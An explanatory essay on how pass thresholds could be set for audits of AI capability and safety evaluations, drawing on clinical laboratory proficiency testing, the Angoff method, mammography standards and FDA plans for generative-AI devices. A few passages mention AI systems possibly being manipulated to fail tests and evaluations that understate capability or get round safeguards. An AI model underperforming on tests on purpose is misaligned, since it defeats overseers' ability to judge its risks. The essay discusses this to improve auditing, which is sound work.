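# Setting pass thresholds for audits of AI capability and safety evaluations

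## What an AI audit can pass or fail

Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw or coach a beginner through a laboratory procedure. Safety evaluations test how the system behaves and how well its safeguards hold when people try to get round them. Developers do much of this testing themselves. In an audit, someone outside the developer checks the system, or the developer's evaluations of it, against a stated standard.

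*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes audits of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify developers' claims about safety and security and to evaluate systems and company practices against relevant standards. Such a standard is of little use until someone sets a pass threshold, the level that counts as good enough. A regulator that orders audits can set the threshold itself, but the laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026 mostly leave it to somebody else.

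### Safeguards, dangerous capabilities and evaluators

Three different things can receive a grade, and the number works differently for each.

A safeguard is anything that keeps a system from giving dangerous help, such as a filter that screens questions and answers. A higher score means a stronger safeguard, so an audit sets a minimum. For example, an evaluator might send 1,000 disguised requests for help with a weapon and require the filter to block at least 990.

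The threshold for a dangerous capability is an upper limit, so the developer hopes for a low score. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute on its first year of testing, describes capability thresholds as specific abilities that indicate potentially severe risk and should trigger action. A system that crosses one may still be released, but it usually needs stronger safeguards, which must meet a threshold of their own.

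Finally, an audit can pass or fail the evaluator, or the evaluation it runs. Either one passes if it detects abilities or flaws that somebody else already knows about, and fails if it misses them.

The capability ceiling works only if the evaluator is competent. Hacking skill is commonly measured with "capture the flag" tasks, which the institute uses extensively and in which the AI system has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Suppose a regulator has 100 such tasks and sets the ceiling at 20 solved. An evaluator runs the tasks and reports that the system solved 8. The regulator cannot tell from that score whether the system is a poor hacker or could have solved 45 if the evaluator had given it a better prompt, more than one attempt and some tools.

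The organiser can check the evaluator with a known-answer test, in which the same evaluator tests another system that is known from long and careful work to solve about 45 of the tasks. If the evaluator reports 44, the earlier score of 8 deserves some trust. If it reports 9, the earlier score is almost no evidence of the first system's ability, because this evaluator reports single-digit scores for strong and weak systems alike.

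Evaluators could realistically underestimate a system because they lack skill at elicitation, which means drawing out what it can do. The AI Security Institute listed its methods as better prompts, adjusted settings, extra training on the type of task, ways round the safeguards, and "scaffolding", meaning software that gives the model tools or queries it repeatedly. The institute wrote that, even with these methods, it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out as much as a well-motivated actor could. It also warned that systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests. It found that performance varied greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to judge how much help a system might give in another.

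Scores also depend on testing time, so two honest evaluators could report different scores for the same system because one had two weeks longer. The institute described three tiers of testing. The lightest uses automated tests that take a few days and give low confidence that they have captured the system's most advanced abilities. The deepest uses full expert attack teams and sometimes trials on human volunteers, and can take several weeks. The institute called it an open question how far the lightest tier can stand in for the deeper ones.

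Safeguard tests have the same weakness, though people notice it less. A filter that blocks 990 of 1,000 attacks has done well only if the attacks were good. Low-effort attacks make a poor filter look strong, which makes a pass more likely, as does low-effort elicitation that makes a capable system look weak. A team can also overstate what a system can do by practising on the same tasks it later uses for the test, so the institute keeps the two sets apart. But low effort is the most common problem when a release date is near, and it nearly always favours the developer.

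### False passes, false fails and two ways to choose the level

A false pass approves something that falls short of the required level, and a false fail rejects something that meets it. A false pass exposes the public to a risk that they believe somebody has ruled out. After a false fail, a developer loses sales or pays for unnecessary safeguards, users go without the product, and a competent auditor may lose its licence.

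An evaluator's miss rate, the share of dangerous systems that it wrongly clears, matters more when more of the systems it audits are dangerous. Suppose 20 of 100 systems have a hacking ability above the ceiling, and assume that every harmless system passes. An evaluator with a miss rate of 60 per cent clears 12 of the 20 dangerous systems, so 12 of its 92 passes, about 13 per cent, are false. An evaluator with a miss rate of 5 per cent clears one of them, so about 1 per cent of its 81 passes are false, but its certificates look the same as the first evaluator's.

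A regulator can reduce one error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. Lowering the hacking ceiling from 20 tasks to 10 would pass fewer dangerous systems and fail more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a better test. Moving the threshold also works only if dangerous systems tend to score higher than harmless ones. The clumsy evaluator in the example gave a score of 9 to a system that could complete 45 tasks, so that system would pass even under the stricter ceiling.

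There are two ways to set a pass threshold. A need-based threshold is the performance required to prevent a particular harm or serve a particular use. A practice-based threshold is set close to the performance that those being tested already achieve.

A threshold based on current practice can differ greatly from one based on tolerable harm. If the best developers' filters block 95 per cent of serious attacks, but an analysis of the possible harm shows that no more than one attack in 1,000 can be allowed through, a 95 per cent threshold would pass the leading companies while allowing fifty times the tolerable number of successful attacks, and a 99.9 per cent threshold would fail every company. Where current practice is already better than anybody needs, a practice-based threshold imposes costs without improving safety.

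### How US laboratories sit their tests

A regulator cannot tell whether an AI model's hacking score is right just by looking at it, and a hospital cannot tell whether a blood result is right that way either. Clinical laboratories have faced this problem for decades, and medicine uses proficiency testing to address it. An organiser sends the laboratory samples for which the organiser already knows the correct results, then grades the results the laboratory reports.

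In the United States, the rules come from the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers. According to CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*, every laboratory with a CLIA certificate must take part in an approved proficiency testing programme if it performs "nonwaived" tests (those not covered by the exemption for simple tests) for substances on a regulated list.

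Three times a year, the laboratory receives five samples for each substance on the list. Each sample has a target value and an acceptance limit, which is how far a result can be from the target and still count as correct. For most tests, the laboratory has to get at least four of the five right.

That design has two levels, which are easy to confuse. The acceptance limit determines whether a single answer is good enough. With a target of 100 and a limit of 10 per cent, a result of 108 is correct and a result of 112 is not. The four-of-five rule then sets how many bad answers a laboratory may give and still pass. A regulator could make the scheme stricter by narrowing the limit to 5 per cent or by requiring five correct answers out of five.

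Laboratory staff must also handle the test samples as they handle patients' specimens, on the same instrument or with the same method, and the same number of times. They may not send the samples to another laboratory. Without this rule, a laboratory could run each sample five times on its best machine and report the average, and its grade would not reflect the service patients receive. An AI evaluator that recognised a known-answer test would be similarly tempted to put its best people on it.

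CMS also applies the idea to individuals. Staff who examine gynaecological slides for signs of cancer must enrol in an approved programme along with their laboratory, because the results depend heavily on the examiner's skill. AI evaluation is more like reading slides than running a blood analyser, since its results depend heavily on how skilfully someone prompts or attacks the system.

### The laws and agreements as of late 2026

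*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent yearly audits of large AI developers. The engrossed bill (the text with the originating chamber's amendments included), the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the requirement to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Audits begin in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on safety frameworks.

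That section mostly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework, which among other things describes the developer's own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature defined the catastrophe as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A need-based threshold would start from such a definition, but the bill doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, or the test result needed to stay below it. Under the bill's plain wording, a developer complies if it chooses a lenient threshold and keeps to it. The main outside influence on its choice is a duty to describe how it takes account of national and international standards and of industry-consensus best practices, which are what developers already do.

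California enacted SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents it as the first framework in the nation for third-party assessment of AI safety risks. The framework covers auditors more than AI systems. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. No developer has to hire a designated organization, and the state disclaims any endorsement of the systems these organizations assess. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

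An earlier draft of the law came closer to setting a threshold. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, a state commission would have published minimum standards for whether a system meets California's legal requirements, and "advanced safety standards" for systems that substantially exceed them and reflect emerging best practices. The law that passed includes neither the commission nor the standards.

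The other Californian law, as reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. They must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests there may be few. More usefully, each auditor must describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols, and list in its report whatever it was unable to assess. These requirements are the closest any of these state laws comes to grading the auditor. But a description is a much weaker check than a test on a sealed sample with a known answer, and neither Californian law requires an auditor to find a planted flaw.

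Articles 55 and 92 of the EU AI Act provide for evaluations of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, but neither article specifies a score. Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Its enforcement powers over these models took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to run their own evaluations, with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice also commit to bringing in external evaluators, with some exceptions.

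The United States has only voluntary arrangements at the federal level so far. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four clauses, which cover internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed. The accord specifies no single testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).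 If those meetings produce a threshold, it will probably start from what the companies already do.

The US government also tests models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The announcement covered research, testing and feedback but included no pass mark. A newer voluntary framework supports the executive order of June 2, 2026. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) lists hardening government and private information systems against outside threats among the order's stated aims.

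Outsiders cannot tell whether that newer framework has a threshold. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, relayed a press report that the government would publish neither the criteria nor the list of participating companies. A month later, on September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the President to release the framework. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details could help attackers and should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide definitions and criteria. His objection applies to both kinds of error, because people who fear a false pass cannot check that the evaluators looked hard enough, and a company that the government turns down cannot show that the result was a false fail.

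The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress, would license verification organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds", as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) explain in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. They support the bill and object that the companies that build the models currently also decide what counts as passing. Their phrase describes a need-based threshold, which the state laws do not, but they do not say who would set the bounds or where.

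None of the published texts described here, then, names a level of performance. They differ more in who hires the auditor:

| Law or agreement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission, which can use its own staff or appoint experts | The article sets no fee for the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer; neither party may have a financial interest in the other | The developer, on terms that cannot depend on the result |
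| California SB 813 | Whoever wants an assessment, from the organisations the state has designated | The assessed party may pay market rates, on terms that cannot depend on the result |
| California AB 1405 | The client, from the state registry | The law permits reasonable compensation and does not name a payer |
| White House accord | Each company | The four clauses do not mention payment |
| Federal voluntary framework | Unpublished | Unpublished |
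| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A market of licensed organisations, in Freedman and Hadfield's description | Their description gives no payment terms |

An auditor paid by the party under audit has a reason to be lenient, even if no fee depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

### Whether evaluations can certify safety

All of this assumes that a pass would be meaningful, which the AI Security Institute doubted. It thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. This was partly because elicitation is difficult. The institute also noted that evaluators often have to test harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that these stand-ins need to be validated too. Some of the risk also lies outside the system, because it depends on who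 uses the system and what other resources they have.

That view carries weight because it comes from a body with, by its own account, one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world. But the post is getting old, since the institute wrote it before changing its name in February 2025. The institute has since added a note about the name without changing the sentence on certification, which is weak evidence that it still holds this view. The statement is best read as a judgement on the methods of 2024, and it is unclear whether the institute would repeat it in late 2026.

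Brundage and colleagues, who support auditing, propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They consider the lowest, AAL-1, equivalent to the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor has more access and also examines the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They add that changes to a system can make parts of an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A certificate from such an audit would need an expiry date and a list of assumptions.

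Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic. They think much of the expertise already exists in independent testing groups, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms, but that no system requires and rewards its use. They disagree with the institute about what holds certification back. Licences and a steady flow of fees should produce good evaluators fairly soon if institutions are the bottleneck, but licensing changes little if the bottleneck is methods, because a licensed evaluator with poor elicitation will still report 8 for a system that can solve 45. The institute's evidence on this point comes from its own testing, whereas Freedman and Hadfield argue largely by comparison with aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where inspectors have had much longer to learn to recognise failures.

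Whether an auditor can justify a certificate depends largely on what it claims. Auditors can already confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, or that a filter blocked a stated share of a stated set of attacks. Illinois asks for little more than the first of these, and the institute's doubts do not rule it out. Certifying that a system cannot do serious harm requires an evaluator that would have found a dangerous ability if the system had one. A developer's promise to follow its own framework is not evidence of that.

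## Setting the level from medical need

Every laboratory result is slightly wrong, so anyone who grades laboratories has to decide how large an error can be before it matters. Medical usefulness criteria base that limit on how accurate a result must be for a doctor to make a diagnosis or choose a treatment. These criteria, which chemists have worked on since the early 1960s, are probably the best-developed need-based thresholds that an AI regulator could learn from.

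### From the normal range to patient outcomes

In 1963 David Tonks, who had compared results from 170 Canadian laboratories, proposed that a laboratory's error should not exceed a quarter of the width of the normal range, expressed as a percentage of the range's midpoint and capped at 10 per cent. If healthy people's results run from 90 to 110, a quarter of the width is 5 and the midpoint is 100, so the laboratory's error may be up to 5 per cent. Doctors compare most results with the normal range, so an error that is small relative to the range seldom makes a healthy person look ill.

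The rule suits diagnosis better than monitoring. The normal range mostly reflects differences between people, and one person's results usually move within a much narrower band. If someone's usual result is 93, a rise to 108 may be important for that person but still be inside the range. Cotlove, Harris and Williams (1970) used repeated blood samples from healthy volunteers to separate variation within a person, variation between people, and variation from the laboratory's own error. They proposed that the laboratory's variation should stay below half the biological variation.

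Other methods followed, and they often gave different limits for the same test. A conference in Stockholm in 1999 put them in order, and a laboratory was to use the highest one for which it had data:

1. Studies of how laboratory error affects patients' outcomes in a particular clinical situation.
2. The effect of error on clinical decisions in general, estimated from biological variation or from doctors' answers about how they would act on a result.
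3. Published recommendations from professional bodies or expert groups.
4. Limits set by regulators or by organisers of proficiency testing.
5. Current practice, as it appears in proficiency testing results or in publications on methods.

A 2014 conference in Milan, organised by the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (EFLM), cut the list to patient outcomes, biological variation and current practice. It dropped recommendations and regulators' limits because they are not methods, and a regulator still needs a method to choose its limit. By the same logic, an AI regulator can't justify a pass threshold by citing another regulator's use of it.

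The Milan conference also matched methods to substances. Setting the level from outcomes suits tests where a known cut-off determines treatment, such as cholesterol. Setting it from biological variation suits substances that the body holds steady, such as sodium. Current practice is the basis for tests where neither method works.

Outcome studies rank highest in both schemes, but very few exist. A direct trial would randomly assign patients to an accurate laboratory or a less accurate one and then count deaths, complications or hospital admissions. Few ethics committees would let a hospital make its test results less accurate on purpose. The effect would also be small, because a slightly wrong result harms a patient only if a doctor acts on it, the action is a mistake, and nobody repeats the test in time. Suppose the better laboratory reduced complications from 10.5 per cent of patients to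 10 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a trial would need about 58,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the laboratories might well replace their instruments before the trial reported.

Researchers can simulate the effect of laboratory error by adding a stated error to patients' values and counting how many patients land on the wrong side of a treatment cut-off. The error includes both imprecision, the random scatter when a laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly, and bias, a consistent error in one direction. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a result above 100, and a patient's true value is 97. With imprecision of 3 per cent and no bias, the result will exceed 100 about 15 per cent of the time. If the laboratory also reads 4 per cent too high, this rises to about 61 per cent. Even with these counts, someone has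 to decide how many wrong treatments are tolerable.

### The formulas and a worked case

Biological variation is easier to measure than outcomes. Researchers take repeated samples from a group of people and calculate two figures, each a standard deviation expressed as a percentage of the average: the within-person variation (W) and the between-person variation (G). The usual formulas are:

- permitted imprecision = 0.5 × W
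- permitted bias = 0.25 × √(W² + G²)
- permitted total error = 1.65 × permitted imprecision + permitted bias

Suppose a substance has a within-person variation of 6 per cent and a between-person variation of 15 per cent. The permitted imprecision is 3 per cent. The permitted bias is a quarter of √(6² + 15²), or about 4.0 per cent. The permitted total error is 1.65 × 3 + 4.0, or about 9.0 per cent. With a target value of 100, a proficiency testing scheme using this limit would accept results from 91 to 109.

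The factor of one half in the imprecision formula limits how much noise the laboratory adds to the patient's own fluctuations. The squares of independent random variations add, so a doctor who follows this patient over time sees a variation of √(36 + 9), or 6.7 per cent, about 12 per cent more than the biology alone would produce. Two successive results must therefore differ by about 18.6 per cent before the doctor can be 95 per cent confident that the patient has changed. That threshold would be 16.6 per cent if the laboratory added no noise, and 23.5 per cent if its imprecision were 6 per cent.

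The bias formula keeps bias small enough for laboratories to share a normal range. Usually 5 per cent of healthy people fall outside that range, half above it and half below. A bias of a quarter of the combined biological variation raises the share to about 5.7 per cent, with most of those people on one side. The factor 1.65 comes from the bell curve, in which 5 per cent of values are more than 1.65 standard deviations above the average. A laboratory with the maximum bias and the maximum imprecision would therefore keep about 95 per cent of its results within the permitted total error.

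Wytze Oosterhuis objected in 2011 that the third formula is too generous. The limit on imprecision assumes no bias, and the limit on bias assumes no imprecision, so a laboratory that reaches both limits degrades its results more than either calculation permits. Many schemes use the sum anyway, partly because proficiency testing usually gives them one result per sample, which combines both errors.

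The one half and the one quarter are also conventions. Someone decided that 12 per cent of extra noise was tolerable, without deriving that figure from patient data. Laboratory medicine deals with this by offering three tiers of limits. The formulas above give the "desirable" limits, the "optimal" tier halves them, and the "minimum" tier multiplies them by one and a half.

The choice of tier can determine how a laboratory is rated. Meyliza, Aryati and Marpaung (2026), in *Longitudinal Sigma-Metric Profiling of Two Clinical Chemistry Platforms*, grade instruments by sigma, a common measure calculated as the permitted total error minus the bias, divided by the imprecision. They treat 6 or more as world class, 4 or more as acceptable for routine control, and less than 3 as unacceptable. The table applies sigma to the illustrative substance and a laboratory with 0.5 per cent bias and 2 per cent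 imprecision.

| Tier | Permitted imprecision | Permitted bias | Permitted total error | Sigma of the same laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1.5% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 2.0 (unacceptable) |
| Desirable | 3.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% | 4.2 (acceptable) |
| Minimum | 4.5% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 6.5 (world class) |

The laboratory is the same in every row. Meyliza and colleagues therefore state the source of each error limit and warn that sigma depends directly on the choice of limit.

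### What biological variation leaves out

The formulas contain no term for harm. A substance that fluctuates a lot in healthy people gets a loose limit even if a wrong result leads to a dangerous treatment. The formulas also leave out the treatment cut-off. The laboratory in the earlier simulation, with 3 per cent imprecision and 4 per cent bias, meets both desirable limits, yet it would send the patient with a true value of 97 for treatment about 61 per cent of the time. The estimates of fluctuation mostly come from healthy volunteers, whose results may fluctuate differently from those of sick people.

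Ricós, Perich and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance to specifications in an external quality assurance program*, analysed eight years of proficiency testing by the Spanish Society of Laboratory Medicine, in which 919 laboratories took part in 2022. In 2019 the scheme stopped using its own database of biological variation to set limits and adopted the EFLM's, which is based on a critical review of the published studies. The permitted error fell from 13.3 to 8.0 per cent for the liver enzyme ALT and from 17.3 to 8.1 per cent for the tumour marker CA 125, but rose from 10.9 to 17.4 per cent for another tumour marker, alpha-fetoprotein. Patients needed the same accuracy before and after the switch, so at least one set of limits was far from what they needed.

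Current practice also influenced the choice of tier. The scheme moved 27 substances from the desirable tier to the optimal one because laboratories had improved, and it moved 10 to a less strict tier because the new estimates produced such tight limits. For 51 of its 184 substances, it set the limit at the 90th percentile of earlier results instead of using biological variation. Such a limit would accept about nine in ten results if laboratories performed as before.

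Ricós and colleagues found that 83 per cent of results met the limits before the switch and 84 per cent afterwards. They use this to answer critics who say that the EFLM's stricter figures push laboratories towards the minimum tier and lower their performance. The similar pass rates are weaker evidence than they look, because the organisers were adjusting the tiers to what laboratories could do, which would tend to keep compliance steady.

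Sodium is the hardest case. The body keeps it so steady that even the minimum tier permits an error of only 1 per cent, or about 1.4 units for a typical result of 140. In the scheme's main programme, with 890 participants, only about half of the results met that limit. In a smaller programme, where a certified reference method supplied the target values, results were consistently too low, by up to 2 per cent, which suggests that the failures reflected real errors rather than an unrealistic limit. A patient with a true value of 137 could get a result of about 134, below the usual cut-off of 135 for low sodium, and be diagnosed with a condition they don't have. A limit based on what laboratories already achieve would have passed most of these results.

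The target value can also hide a problem. For total protein, the share of acceptable results in the smaller programme fell from 80–90 per cent to 65 per cent, possibly because a widely used instrument started to read low in 2020. The main programme showed nothing wrong, because it compared each laboratory with the average of others using the same instrument, and their results had all drifted. A regulator that graded each AI evaluator against the average of its peers would have the same problem. If the evaluators all used the same weak prompts, their results would agree but all underestimate the system.

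How strict a limit should be also depends on what happens to those who miss it. Ricós and colleagues defend strict limits for schemes like theirs, which aim to improve laboratories. They say that compulsory schemes use broader limits to exclude only a few poor performers. The US acceptance limits belong to a compulsory scheme, and sources disagree about how much they reflect biological variation.

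### Expert judgement and the Angoff method

These formulas need a measurable quantity that fluctuates naturally. Reading an X-ray, advising a patient and probing an AI system for dangerous abilities have no such quantity. In these cases experts usually set the level, and it is difficult to get them to do more than name a round number such as 70 per cent.

In 1971, the American psychologist William Angoff described the most widely known procedure, which is for written examinations. The organiser assembles a panel of people who know the job well. They first agree on a description of the minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Working alone, each expert then estimates the probability that such a candidate would answer each question correctly. It may help to imagine 100 of these candidates and guess how many would get the question right. The organiser adds up each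 expert's estimates to get the score that expert expects from a borderline candidate, then averages the totals across the panel.

Here is a small example with three experts and five questions:

| Question | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

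The average of the three totals is 3.2 out of 5, or 64 per cent, so a candidate needs four correct answers to pass. Many panels then hold a second round, in which the experts see each other's estimates, discuss the questions they disagree on, and revise. The organiser may also show them how real candidates performed, or how many would fail at the proposed mark.

The main advantage over a fixed percentage is that the pass mark adjusts to the difficulty of the questions. If next year's exam is harder, the experts' estimates fall and the pass mark falls with them, so a candidate still needs roughly the same ability to pass. This would matter for AI evaluations, where test tasks go out of date quickly and their replacements are rarely equally difficult.

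But the result depends heavily on the panel. If a colleague with the same views as Expert B replaced Expert C, the average would fall to 3.0 and a candidate with three correct answers would pass. Experts can also find it hard to picture a borderline candidate, since they may have forgotten what beginners find difficult. More fundamentally, their picture of minimal competence comes partly from the colleagues they have worked with. The method gives a need-based threshold only as far as the panel thinks about what a patient needs from the candidate, and readers can't tell from the average whether it did.

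### Minimum criteria for reading mammograms

In 2010 Patricia Carney and colleagues used a version of the Angoff method to set minimum criteria for doctors who read screening mammograms (breast X-rays of women without symptoms). HealthDay's *Performance Cut Points for Mammogram Interpreters ID'd* reported that 10 expert radiologists considered a hypothetical group of 100 doctors, rather than test questions, and identified the cut-offs for minimally acceptable performance. After each round the organisers showed the panel a summary of everyone's cut-offs. In a second phase, the experts also saw how real radiologists performed and what effect the proposed cut-offs would have, and they rescored until they reached consensus.

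They settled on these ranges:

| Measure | What it counts | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of cancers that the reader flags | 75% or more |
| Specificity | Share of women without cancer whom the reader clears | 88–95% |
| Recall rate | Share of all women called back for more tests | 5–12% |
| Predictive value of a recall | Share of recalled women who have cancer | 3–8% |
| Predictive value of a biopsy recommendation | Share of women recommended for biopsy who have cancer | 20–40% |
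| Cancer detection rate | Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 2.5 or more |

Four of the measures have an upper limit as well as a lower one. A reader who clears 99 per cent of healthy women may have reached that figure by calling back only the most obvious cases and missing early cancers. Safeguards on AI systems involve a similar trade-off, since a filter can block every attack by refusing nearly every request.

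Between 18 and 28 per cent of practising radiologists fell outside the ranges for sensitivity and cancer detection, and between 34 and 49 per cent fell outside those for the other four measures. Carney and colleagues estimated that, if these doctors improved enough to meet the ranges, then for every 100,000 women screened, screening would find 14 more cancers and cause 880 fewer false alarms. The estimate assumes that extra training works, which the study did not test.

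The panel was evidently willing to set a level that many in its own profession did not meet, so expert judgement doesn't have to reproduce current practice. But the organisers had told the experts that a doctor outside the range would be considered for additional training, and the panel would probably have chosen looser limits if it had expected those doctors to lose their licences. The experts also saw data on current performance before they finished. Nobody can tell from the final numbers how much of the level came from women's needs and how much from a wish to keep the number of failures manageable.

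*Diagnostic Mammography* later applied the same approach to doctors who examine women after an abnormal screening result or because of a lump, again using data on real performance to show the experts the effect of each cut-off. Another panel of six breast-imaging experts set its ranges before it saw any such data. That order lets a regulator compare the level the experts chose on the merits with the level they accepted once they knew who would fail.

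### The FDA's "board exam" for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is now considering something similar for AI. On August 18, 2026, it released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text or images. According to the agency's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. Comments are open until October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency has received more than 500.

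The FDA's press release describes a "competency assessment" inspired by the way physicians are trained and evaluated. The "board exam" label comes from the headline of DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The reasoning is that nobody can test a device on everything a user might type into it, and medicine already licenses people under the same constraint. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* quotes the agency as saying that clinicians "are not evaluated through exhaustive testing of every scenario they may encounter".

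The assessment would begin with benchmarking, or standard tests away from patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, including recognising an emergency, staying within the device's intended role, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Some penalise errors in both directions, as the mammography ranges do. A device does harm if it falsely reassures a patient, but also if it sends everybody to the emergency department. The tests would cover the finished device, with its prompts, filters and user interface, not just the underlying AI model.

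Clinical confirmation would follow. Depending on the risk, a manufacturer might test the device on past patients' records, run it in a real clinic with its answers hidden from staff, test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or carry out a prospective study.

The paper discusses whom the device should match but gives no passing score. DHInsights quotes two candidates, a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care or "a median clinician in practice". According to the law firm WSGR, the agency also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist appointment or no care at all. For some uses, the test might grade the clinician and the device working together.

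These comparators could give quite different pass thresholds. Suppose that the median clinician recognises 85 of 100 emergencies, a panel discussing each case recognises 96, and patients on their own seek urgent help in 60. A device that recognises 88 would pass if compared with the median clinician or with patients on their own, but fail if compared with the panel. The agency has not specified which comparator to use.

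The median clinician is a practice-based standard. If clinicians commonly miss 15 emergencies in 100, a device can miss 15 and pass, whether or not patients could tolerate that many. The median differs from the borderline candidate in the Angoff method because about half of practising clinicians perform below it, so a device would have to meet a level that many licensed doctors do not. The standard can reasonably be stricter for the device, since it repeats its blind spot wherever it is installed, while a doctor's blind spot affects only that doctor's patients. Comparing the device with no care at all is closer to medical need, because it measures whether patients are better off, but it could justify a fairly poor device in places with few doctors.

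The agency does take account of harm elsewhere in the paper, where it suggests placing each function of a device on a grid according to how independently it acts and the consequences of relying on a wrong answer. In the paper's examples, as given by Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the amount of evidence could rise with the risk, but the paper does not set out what scrutiny would apply to each part of the grid. More evidence makes a measured score more reliable without raising the required score, so a manufacturer could run a very thorough study and still compare its chest-pain adviser with the median clinician.

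*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) makes a more basic criticism. Device makers normally state what a device must do and derive their acceptance criteria from that statement. The discussion paper expects manufacturers to fix acceptance criteria in advance, but according to Lenz it does not discuss how to write that statement for a device whose answers vary. She thinks this question should arguably have come before any discussion of risk or methods. Fixing the criteria in advance stops a manufacturer from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but the manufacturer can still choose an easy one.

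The analogy with doctors is also imperfect, because examiners test only a small part of what a doctor must know. They infer the rest from long experience of which kinds of knowledge people tend to have together, and from years of supervised practice. AI systems can combine abilities in ways that people seldom do, so the same inference may not hold for them. DHInsights reports that an early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing examination in 2023, and hardly anyone took that as grounds to let it treat patients. The clinical confirmation stage is meant to cover this gap, and how well it does so depends largely on how demanding it is.

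In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Lunde blames poor financial incentives, the difficulty of running trials across several hospitals, and a clearance route that lets manufacturers rely on similarity to older devices.

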